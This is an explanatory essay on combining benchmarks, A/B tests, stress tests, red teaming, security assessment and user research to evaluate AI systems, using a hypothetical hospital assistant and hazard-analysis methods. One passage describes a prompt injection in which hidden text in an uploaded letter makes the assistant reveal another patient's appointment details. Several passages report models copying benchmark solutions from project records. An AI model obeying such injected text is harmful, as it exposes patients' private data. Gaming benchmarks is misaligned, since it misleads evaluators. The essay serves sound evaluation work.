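# Combining stress tests, security assessment and user research to evaluate AI systems

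## Four ways to evaluate an AI system

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system performs and how it affects people. Developers evaluate a product to improve it or decide whether to release it, buyers to choose between products, and regulators and outside researchers to judge whether it is safe. They use methods from older fields, including statistics, engineering, computer security and product design. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) count open-ended probing and the study of real users as evaluation, alongside fixed tests. They add that whatever the measurement, someone still has to decide what result is good enough.

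### The model and the system around it

Much confusion about what an evaluation shows comes from loose use of the words "model" and "system". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers, laws, standards and policy documents and found that many definitions leave the boundary between the two unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. On this definition, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of every conversation) belongs to the system, not the model, as does a database of documents that the product searches before it answers. Input and output filters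 are harder to classify because some contain trained parameters of their own.

For example, a hospital might offer patients an assistant on its website that answers questions about symptoms, books appointments and reads letters they upload, such as a referral from a family doctor. The model is a general-purpose language model that the hospital licenses from a developer. The hospital adds the rest of the system: instructions on when to send people to the emergency department, leaflets on common conditions, a connection to the appointment calendar, software that turns uploaded letters into text, a filter for dangerous advice, and the chat window.

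Testing the model alone cannot settle how such an assistant behaves. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express this as B = f(M, S, C). Deployed behaviour B depends on the model's weights M, the scaffolding S (instructions, memory, retrieval, tools, interface) and the context C (the users, the task, the arrangements for oversight). They imagine two clinical products with identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model get details of medical history, current medication and allergies before giving any recommendation. The products behave differently, but any test of M gives the same result for both. An evaluator also cannot assume that scaffolding that works with one model will work with another. Vishwarupe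 and colleagues tested three leading models in four kinds of scaffolding. Instructions meant to help users check an answer raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much a model's surroundings matter in practice. The experiment put 401 questions from two safety benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant by two routes, the programming interface (API) that most benchmark studies use and the ChatGPT website. Each question was asked three times by each route, with web search on and with it off. Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between the routes, while web search lowered it by up to 8 points. The routes differed more visibly in refusals and sources. When the model refused a question by one route, it often answered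 it by the other, and the two routes frequently cited different sources even when the answers agreed. The experiment covers one company's product, without a login, on questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so its figures may not apply to an assistant with access to a calendar and patients' letters. It is still good evidence that a model's API score differs somewhat from the product's score.

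Risk also depends on how a system is used. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note that the same language model could be used both to help with creative writing and to summarise patient records, and that the medical use carries far more risk.

### What each method shows

Evaluators look for faults, which are defects in the system that can lead to harm or failure in use. A failure is the event itself, such as the assistant giving a patient wrong advice. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes much the same distinction, using definitions from an international software standard. The hospital assistant could have at least four kinds of fault, and a different method suits each.

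Quantitative metrics measure how well a system does on average. Evaluators usually compare models or systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once a product is live, its owner can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares aggregate measures. Suppose that in 4 of every 100 conversations about symptoms, the assistant recommends a routine appointment to someone who needs a doctor that day. The wrong answers read as smoothly as the right ones. A nurse who checks 20 conversations at random has a 44% chance of finding no such error (0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times). Even if she finds one, she would have to count errors over many more conversations to tell whether the rate is 1% or 10%.

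A stress test puts a system under rare, difficult or degraded conditions to see how it fails. On most days the hospital's calendar software confirms each booking within a second. One Monday morning it stalls, and the assistant tells the patient the appointment is booked without having received a confirmation. A tester who deliberately slows the calendar down can find this failure within minutes, but the failure would barely change the monthly average of successful bookings.

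A security assessment shows what an adversary can achieve. It examines the whole system against a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they could damage. Reviewers study the design, and testers attack the system with its owner's permission. In the hospital, an attacker could upload a letter containing hidden text that the model treats as an instruction, causing the assistant to reveal another patient's appointment details. Security specialists call this a prompt injection. Ordinary patients do not write such letters, so even a long record of ordinary use may not reveal the fault.

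Red teaming, an interactive attempt by people or programs to make a system behave in ways it should not, overlaps with both stress testing and security assessment. Khlaaf explains that in computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs, which she thinks would often be better called "boundary or stress testing". The Microsoft team does both kinds of work, with testers playing attackers as well as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is not benchmarking, because a safety benchmark measures kinds of harm that were defined when it was built, while a red team can find new ones.

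User experience research studies how people understand, use and react to a product. Researchers observe and interview people and run surveys and experiments. Some also run field tests, in which ordinary people use the system for their own or realistic purposes. In the hospital example, the problem might be that patients misread a true statement. The assistant writes that nothing in the patient's description points to an emergency, which a benchmark would mark as correct. Patients take this as a doctor's all-clear and stay at home, including those who left out the one symptom that mattered.

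*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports something close to this in a randomised study. In it, 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios with the help of a language model or any other source they liked. The models alone named the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. The gap was narrower for the choice of what to do next, with 56.3% for the models alone and less than 44.2% for people using them. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and a newer one might ask better questions and convey more of its medical knowledge to the patient. But it is hard to attribute a gap of 60 points to the models' age, since these same models had the medical knowledge.

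Evaluators have studied AI outputs far more often than they have studied people. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023, and the large majority covered what systems can produce. In a comment on this work, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, puts the shares at 85.6% for capabilities, 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for wider effects on society.

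### The case for combining them

In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, a chapter on search engines and other ways of finding information, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) argue that red teaming "has to be combined" with other types of stress testing, a security assessment and an evaluation of what actual users experience. They hold that any evaluation method has to be combined with others.

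They argue that benchmarks serve to compare models, not to evaluate the applications that people use. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, scores models on fairness, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, but they point out that even such a collection may leave out what matters most in a given application. A hospital could use a medical benchmark to choose which model to license and still not know whether its assistant reads referral letters properly.

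The difficulty remains when evaluators test the finished application. Offline tests, which evaluators run without live users, may not reflect what people really do or how performance changes over time. Online tests observe live users, but they capture only what engineers have set the software to record. If the assistant's log records only completed bookings and conversation length, a patient who leaves satisfied with a good answer and one who leaves falsely reassured can produce the same entry.

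One weakness of red teaming is that a short list of faults may mean either that the system has few or that the team failed to find them. Mitra and colleagues observe that results may differ depending on whether a language model or thousands of people write the risky prompts. They also cite an earlier finding that models trained on human preferences became harder to red team as they grew larger.

These reasons support only part of the conclusion. They show why scores and red teaming need to be combined with other methods. They do not show that security assessments or user studies are incomplete in the same way, so the claim about "any evaluation method" rests on analogy. The generalisation is plausible, but the chapter by Mitra and colleagues is a survey with recommendations. It reports no trial comparing the results of combining the methods with those of using one method more thoroughly.

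### Missed faults or different questions

What such a trial would have to look like depends on what the claim means, and it can mean two things.

It may mean that every method misses some faults, so two methods together find more than one. Suppose that a red team finds 40 faults in the hospital assistant, a user study finds 25, and 15 appear on both lists. Together they find 50, 10 more than the red team found alone. Whether those 10 justify the cost of the user study depends on what else the money could have bought. If the red team could have found 12 more for the same money, and the faults matter equally, the hospital should have paid for more red teaming. Evidence for this reading therefore has to come from studies that apply several methods to the same system with comparable effort and match the faults each method finds.

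Or the claim may mean that the methods answer different questions, so no amount of one can replace another. A red team could work on the assistant for a year without learning what share of patients understand its replies. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate this with misinformation. Evaluators can see from a system's output whether it produces false statements. Only a study of people can show whether readers believe them, because that depends on who is reading and how the product labels its content. Whether the falsehoods spread through a society also depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions.

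Testing the different-questions reading requires checking whether one method's results predict another's, which lists of faults do not show. If benchmark scores reliably predicted how patients would fare, a hospital could evaluate a system without involving patients. In the medical advice study, neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures of the human participants. This strongly supports the different-questions reading, though the study covered only three models and ten scenarios.

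Writers on evaluation tend to use "triangulating" both for comparing measurements of the same quantity and for combining measurements of different ones, without distinguishing the two. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, find static benchmarks, red teaming exercises and case-by-case audits all insufficient, and recommend "triangulating" the results of several methods because no single instrument is perfect. They make this point while discussing the history of the thermometer. Thermometers all measure temperature, so when two disagree, at least one is wrong. Later they use the same word for combining measurements of the accuracy, believability and spread of misinformation, which are three separate quantities. A system can give accurate answers that most users misunderstand, so a high score for accuracy and a low score for user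 understanding can both be correct.

The questions also overlap somewhat. Khlaaf defines safety work as keeping a system from harming the world around it, and security work as protecting the system from hostile people or conditions in that world. But she allows that a threat can count as one type of hazard, so a broad safety analysis can often cover the threat model, and she treats privacy as part of both safety and security. The hospital's letter reader shows how this overlap could occur. Suppose a patient photographs a referral together with half of another page, and the model treats a stray line on that page as an instruction. A stress tester working through bad photographs would then find the same fault that an attacker would have used.

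## What quantitative metrics show and what they miss

How far anyone can trust a benchmark score or the result of an A/B test depends on choices that evaluators make at each step.

### How a benchmark produces a score

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision that the score will inform, working back to the capability that matters and the level at which it matters, and agreeing on that level before anyone sees a result. The paper focuses on dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but the same order suits the hospital. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models and cares most about whether each can tell which patients need a doctor that day. Its staff write 2,000 short descriptions of symptoms, doctors agree on the right level of urgency for each, and the hospital decides in advance to reject any model that scores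 below 90%.

The 2,000 descriptions stand in for everything patients might write, so it matters how the staff choose them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% drew even some of their tasks at random from a defined range, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. Textbook cases could similarly mislead the hospital, because patients in textbooks usually mention the symptom that matters.

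The staff then run each model on every description, and they must set the wording of the prompt, the tools, the length limits and the number of attempts. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI on a benchmark of 500 programming problems, shows how many choices this involves. The model receives a copy of a software project and a bug report, and must change the code to fix the bug. Epoch AI caps the amount of text the model can process, blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix. When the institute upgraded its scaffolding in February 2026, scores rose significantly.

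Scoring is simplest when each task has one right answer. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% score at least partly by exact match with a stored answer. Exact matching works for the level of urgency but not for the explanation the patient reads, which a doctor or another language model has to grade. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends grading every model by the same criteria, but accepts that evaluators may need to adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the best it can do.

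The headline score is the average of the graded answers, and quite different patterns of error can produce the same average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes two groups of tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%: questions about small tables and arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Compared with the arguments, the models were more consistent on the table questions when they repeated the same question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. In a hospital, staff can find and correct an error that recurs with one symptom, whereas an intermittent error could reach any patient.

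The last step is to calculate the margin of error. For a score p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that scores 90% on 2,000 descriptions has a margin of about 1.3 percentage points, and with 500 descriptions it would be 2.6. NIST points out that this margin applies to the model's expected score on the wider set of similar questions from which the benchmark's own come. If the claim concerns only the benchmark's questions, the correct margin is narrower. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider set. The hospital needs the wider margin because its patients' descriptions will differ from the 2,000 its staff wrote. Many benchmark designers skip this step. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of cases.

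### How an A/B test compares two versions

An A/B test needs a live product. Suppose the hospital has written new instructions that make the assistant ask one more question before it gives advice. Software randomly assigns each patient to the old or the new version and keeps them on it throughout the test. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, illness and everything else, recorded or not. Because both versions run during the same weeks, an outbreak of flu affects both. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the new instructions are the likely cause.

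The hospital chooses its measures before the test begins. They might include patients' ratings, messages per conversation, and the shares of patients who book an appointment and who come back within a week. Suppose 20,000 patients use each version, and 40% book with the old one and 41.5% with the new. The margin of error on that difference is about one percentage point, so the new instructions probably raise bookings by about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The increase is good only if the extra patients needed an appointment, which the booking count does not show.

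### Where metrics have the advantage

Quantitative metrics detect small differences better than any other method, and benchmarks have the added advantage that both models can answer the same questions. Suppose a hospital is comparing two models that score 91.5% and 90%, a difference too small for interviews or red teaming to establish. If each model answered a different set of 2,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.8 points, and the hospital could not tell which model was better. When both answer the same 2,000, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the first model alone is right on 60 questions and the second alone on 30, the margin of error falls to about 0.9 points, and the first model is very probably better at this task.

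A benchmark is also easy to repeat. Once the hospital has the descriptions and the grader, it can rerun the benchmark overnight whenever the developer updates the model or someone edits the instructions, and compare the results directly. A second round of red teaming is harder to compare with the first, because the testers have learned from it. An A/B test takes longer and exposes patients to an unproven version, but unlike an offline test, it measures how a change affects real users.

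Published scores are often hard to reproduce or compare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings for generating answers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A hospital can avoid most of these problems by running its own benchmark with fixed settings instead of comparing scores from two developers' announcements.

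### Failures too rare to move an average

If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, its score falls by only 0.1 percentage points. For a model that scores about 90% on 2,000 descriptions, the margin of error is 1.3 points, too wide to reveal such a drop. Even if the hospital counted dangerous answers separately and found none, it could not conclude that the assistant never gives them.

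Suppose every conversation has the same small chance p of a serious failure, independent of the others. The chance that n conversations in a row go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n conversations without a failure, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for medical trials in which no patient suffers harm. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, p is very close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30, an approximation known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

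After 3,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital with 500 conversations a day would see a failure every other day on average. A national health service using the same assistant for a million conversations a day could see up to about 1,000 failures daily. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take three million clean trials.

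Even this limit holds only under three conditions, which AI tests often fail to meet. First, the trials have to resemble real use, and tidy descriptions written by hospital staff are a poor substitute for what a frightened person types on a phone at night. Second, the trials have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 300 cases in ten wordings each, and a model that gets a case wrong does so in every wording, the effective number is closer to 300 and the limit closer to 1 in 100. Third, graders have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which covers medical treatments, advises readers of a study that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the hospital's grader catches only half of all dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000.

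A/B tests have the same weakness, and they can compare failure rates only after failures occur. If the old version misses one emergency in every 10,000 patients, it will miss about two in a group of 20,000. A new version that missed twice as many would miss about four, and a difference that small often arises by chance.

### Whether a score measures what it is said to measure

Running more trials makes a score more precise but cannot show that it measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about the ability or quality it stands for. They found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed included evidence of construct validity.

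SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark's validity can fail even when its designers take care over it. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then keeping 500. A model passes a problem if its code passes hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. For more than a year, developers quoted the score when they released new models. Then the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI examined whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown.

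*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, covers 138 problems that the company picked because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description did not request. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

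The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model had struggled with, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated. But the 82 problems OpenAI found mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 have bad tests, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best models scored 80.9%, which left little room for higher scores to reflect better programming.

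Models could still gain points if their training data included the answers. The problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting that the description leaves out, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe models from three companies, including OpenAI itself, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. This is strong evidence that the models had been exposed to the benchmark, but it does not show how many points each model gained as a result.

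OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed", and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The leading models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

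Those audits mostly concern good solutions that fail, but bad solutions can also pass. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four software maintainers review 296 AI-written fixes to their projects for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some did not fix the bug or broke something else. METR concludes that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real bug reports. It does not conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one attempt and no feedback.

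METR also had the maintainers look at a few fixes that had failed the tests, and they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 bug reports. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, whose reviewers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers asked whether particular failed solutions were correct. A solution can be wrong even if the test it failed was unfair. Twenty-seven bug reports are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

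Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with one another. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models similarly, and benchmarks that measure different properties should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for the same kind of safety often agreed only weakly. When the researchers scored BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, for accuracy, it ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a developer could appear to have reduced bias when its model has simply become better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues caution that the weak agreement may mean only that benchmark designers define safety in different but legitimate ways.

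The hospital could check its 2,000 descriptions in the same way. Doctors could grade a few hundred real conversations with each of several models, and the hospital could see whether scores on the descriptions rank the models in the same order as the doctors' grades. If scores on a general medical exam match the doctors' ranking just as well, the descriptions may be measuring medical knowledge rather than the ability to recognize urgent cases.

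### What nobody chose to measure

Even a valid metric covers only what someone chose to record. The International Network warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour qualities that a machine can score easily over those they care about. A/B tests are similarly biased towards what software can log, and patients who give up halfway usually leave no rating. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, even though the update had done well in its A/B test. Because an A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, it also misses faults that the old and new assistants share, such as falsely reassuring the same proportion of patients.

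Many of these gaps are failings of particular metrics, and the hospital should build better ones. It can report scores separately for patients who write in a second language, so that the average doesn't hide a poor result for a small group. It can count a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary appointment, and add more descriptions of conditions that kill quickly. Keeping the questions private reduces the chance that a model has seen the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme NIST has started that tests models on data their developers have not seen. To measure what happens after the conversation, the hospital can link the assistant's records to its admissions and count the people who arrived by ambulance two days after being told to rest.

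But that count is available only after the harm has happened, and it does not explain the cause. The hospital would still not know whether the advice was wrong or the patient misread it. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they cannot account for how people interpret and act on AI output. Better test questions would not fix this, since benchmark scores in the medical advice study did not predict how well people did when using the same models.

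The rule of three also cannot bound the failure rate under deliberate attack, because it assumes that test conversations resemble future ones, and attackers look for ones that don't. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uploads can occur every time for someone who has learned how to write a letter that triggers it.

Evaluators also have to think of a failure or see it happen before they can define a metric for it. The hospital, for example, could easily count the appointments the assistant confirmed without entering them in the calendar, but only once someone knew to look for them.

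## Stress testing and red teaming

Safety engineers need to know what to test before an accident happens, so they begin with a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could contribute to harm, and then choose their tests. Many benchmark designers start from tasks or data they already have. For example, a hospital that tests its assistant on a medical exam learns how well it answers exam questions. To begin with a hazard analysis, the hospital would pick a possible harm, such as a patient staying at home with a stroke, and ask how the assistant could lead to it. The cause may lie in the calendar, the letter reader or the staff's own instructions.

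### From possible harm to a test

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts divide a system into parts or steps and list what each one has to do and how it could fail. For each failure, they record the effect, the cause and the means of detecting it. They then score, from 1 to 10, how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is to occur, and how likely the failure is to escape notice. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

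The hospital might score a false booking confirmation 7 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection, since nobody would notice until the day of the appointment. Multiplying these scores gives 189. A chat window that fails to load might score 3 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 1 for detection, since everyone would notice at once, which gives 15. However, the product can rank a less severe failure first, as when overlooking the signs of a stroke scores 10, 2 and 6 (120) and sending the wrong leaflet scores 4, 6 and 6 (144). The hospital should therefore look at its most severe failures separately, whatever their product.

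FMEA works less well when every part does its job and the harm comes from how the parts fit together. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. Engineers expected the sensors to give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software treated the false signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, call such cases "unsafe but not unreliable", whereas a chat window that keeps crashing may be unreliable but not unsafe.

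System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. It treats a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains that a controller infers its situation from feedback and chooses its commands accordingly. The lander's software inferred its situation wrongly, so it gave a command that would have been right on the ground but instead destroyed the spacecraft. Analysts work through losses, hazards, the control structure, unsafe control actions and causal scenarios, in that order. Applying these steps to the hospital assistant leads to two stress tests.

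The staff first name the losses they want to prevent, such as the death or avoidable injury of a patient. They then look for hazards, which VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes as states that precede a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. One hazard is that a patient who needs a doctor wrongly believes they have an appointment. Another is that a patient who needs emergency care believes it is safe to wait.

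Next they draw the control structure. The assistant directs patients by giving advice and confirming appointments. It gets feedback from the patients' messages, the text extracted from their letters and the calendar's replies. Hospital staff direct the assistant through its instructions and see the results in its logs. Clinic managers can also change the calendar, and when the staff add this to the diagram, they notice that nothing informs the assistant of a change.

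For every control action, the staff then ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, take it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For example, it can be unsafe to omit emergency advice, to give it only after ten questions about something else, or to confirm an appointment that does not exist.

A causal scenario explains how an unsafe action could happen. For example, a patient books an appointment for Thursday, and the assistant correctly confirms it. On Tuesday a manager cancels Thursday's clinic. On Wednesday the patient returns to the conversation and asks whether the appointment still stands. The assistant finds its earlier confirmation and answers yes, although the calendar, the manager and the model have all worked as intended. To test for this, the staff book an appointment, cancel the clinic and ask the same question. The assistant passes if it checks the calendar before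 it answers.

The other test concerns false reassurance. A woman who has hit her head uploads a two-page letter, and the blurred second page lists a blood thinner. People who take blood thinners are more likely to bleed inside the skull after such a blow. The software passes on the text it can read without marking the gap, so the letter looks complete to the model and the assistant advises rest. The staff can test this with a clear and a blurred version of the same letter. With the blurred version, the assistant passes if, before giving advice, it either points out that it could not read part of the letter or asks about medication.

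### Evidence on hazard analysis for AI

Rismani and colleagues tried both FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image product. They looked at how developers prepare the training data, how the model works with the filters around it, and how a filmmaker might use the finished product. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. At these three stages, FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

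With both methods, the analysts found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data could also remove new English words. Many new words come from marginalised groups, so the product might not recognise words their artists use. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the people responsible for ethics sending their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. In Rismani and colleagues' example, the product team also never saw the results of the filter that checks finished images, and nobody could find either problem by testing the model.

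The case study was a proof of concept. The researchers did the analyses themselves, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their lists against published literature but did not test whether the failures occur. The study shows that people can find plausible hazards without knowing how a model works inside, but it does not show how many of those hazards are real or how many the researchers missed.

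Leveson and Thomas make the much larger claim that, in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that older methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent trials would carry more weight. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026), which applies STPA to safety tools built around language models, calls such methods labour-intensive and treats their cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Its analysis does support looking beyond the model, since the hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved.

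AI practitioners have liked the structure of both methods but doubted whether they could use them. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who assess social and ethical risks at six companies. One interviewee said that for some harms, nobody knows whether the chance is 10% or 90%, which makes FMEA scores hard to assign. Others pointed out that FMEA has no step for considering how people interact with the system. Several asked how either method could work for a general-purpose model with no defined application. These are first impressions, since interviewees got about five minutes' introduction to each method, with a car tyre or a surgical technique as the example.

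The doubt about general-purpose models is serious for their developers, but much less so for the hospital, which knows its patients, its calendar and its emergency department. The hospital can do its own analysis even if the company that supplies the model cannot anticipate every use. MIT researchers have used STPA to examine health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

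### Changing one condition at a time

The clear and blurred letters form a perturbation test, in which the tester changes one condition, holds everything else constant and compares the results. Without the clear version, the staff could not tell whether bad advice came from the blur or whether the model handles head injuries badly even when the letter is legible.

They also have to repeat the test with the unchanged version, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the advice changes in 6% of cases when the staff upload the same clear letter twice, and in 21% when they blur a page, the blur accounts for about 15 percentage points. They have to decide beforehand whether the advice ought to change. The assistant should give the same advice if the font is different, but be more cautious if a medication list is missing.

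*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed why such tests matter. The researchers trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models in a group scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores spread much further apart under stress, for example on distorted photographs or on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally good models a developer ends up with. Most of these models did a single task, so the figures do not carry over to a modern assistant, but the reasoning still applies, because two models with the same benchmark score can differ in how well they handle a blurred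 letter.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied perturbation tests to medical questions that come with an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. They tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, mainly on multiple-choice questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. For some tests they used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

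| Change | Questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
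| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped so that another option is correct | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without seeing an image, while guessing among the five options would give about 35 correct answers. Some of the questions are public, so they may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have used clues in the options. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to the level of chance. This supports the second explanation, or at least the idea that the model had memorized which options go together.

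The evidence from reordering the answer options is weaker. Without the image, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right after the reordering, which Gu and colleagues treat as a sign that models rely on the position of the answers. With the image, it got 8 more right, which they attribute partly to chance. A difference of 10 questions on a single reordering could also be due to chance. Another model, o4-mini, scored the same without the image before and after the reordering.

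GPT-5's score fell by more than 30 points when the images were swapped, although a model that reads images properly should have changed its answers to match. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may simply be harder to interpret, which would mean that two conditions had changed at once. Giving both sets of images to doctors would have shown how much harder, if at all, the new ones were.

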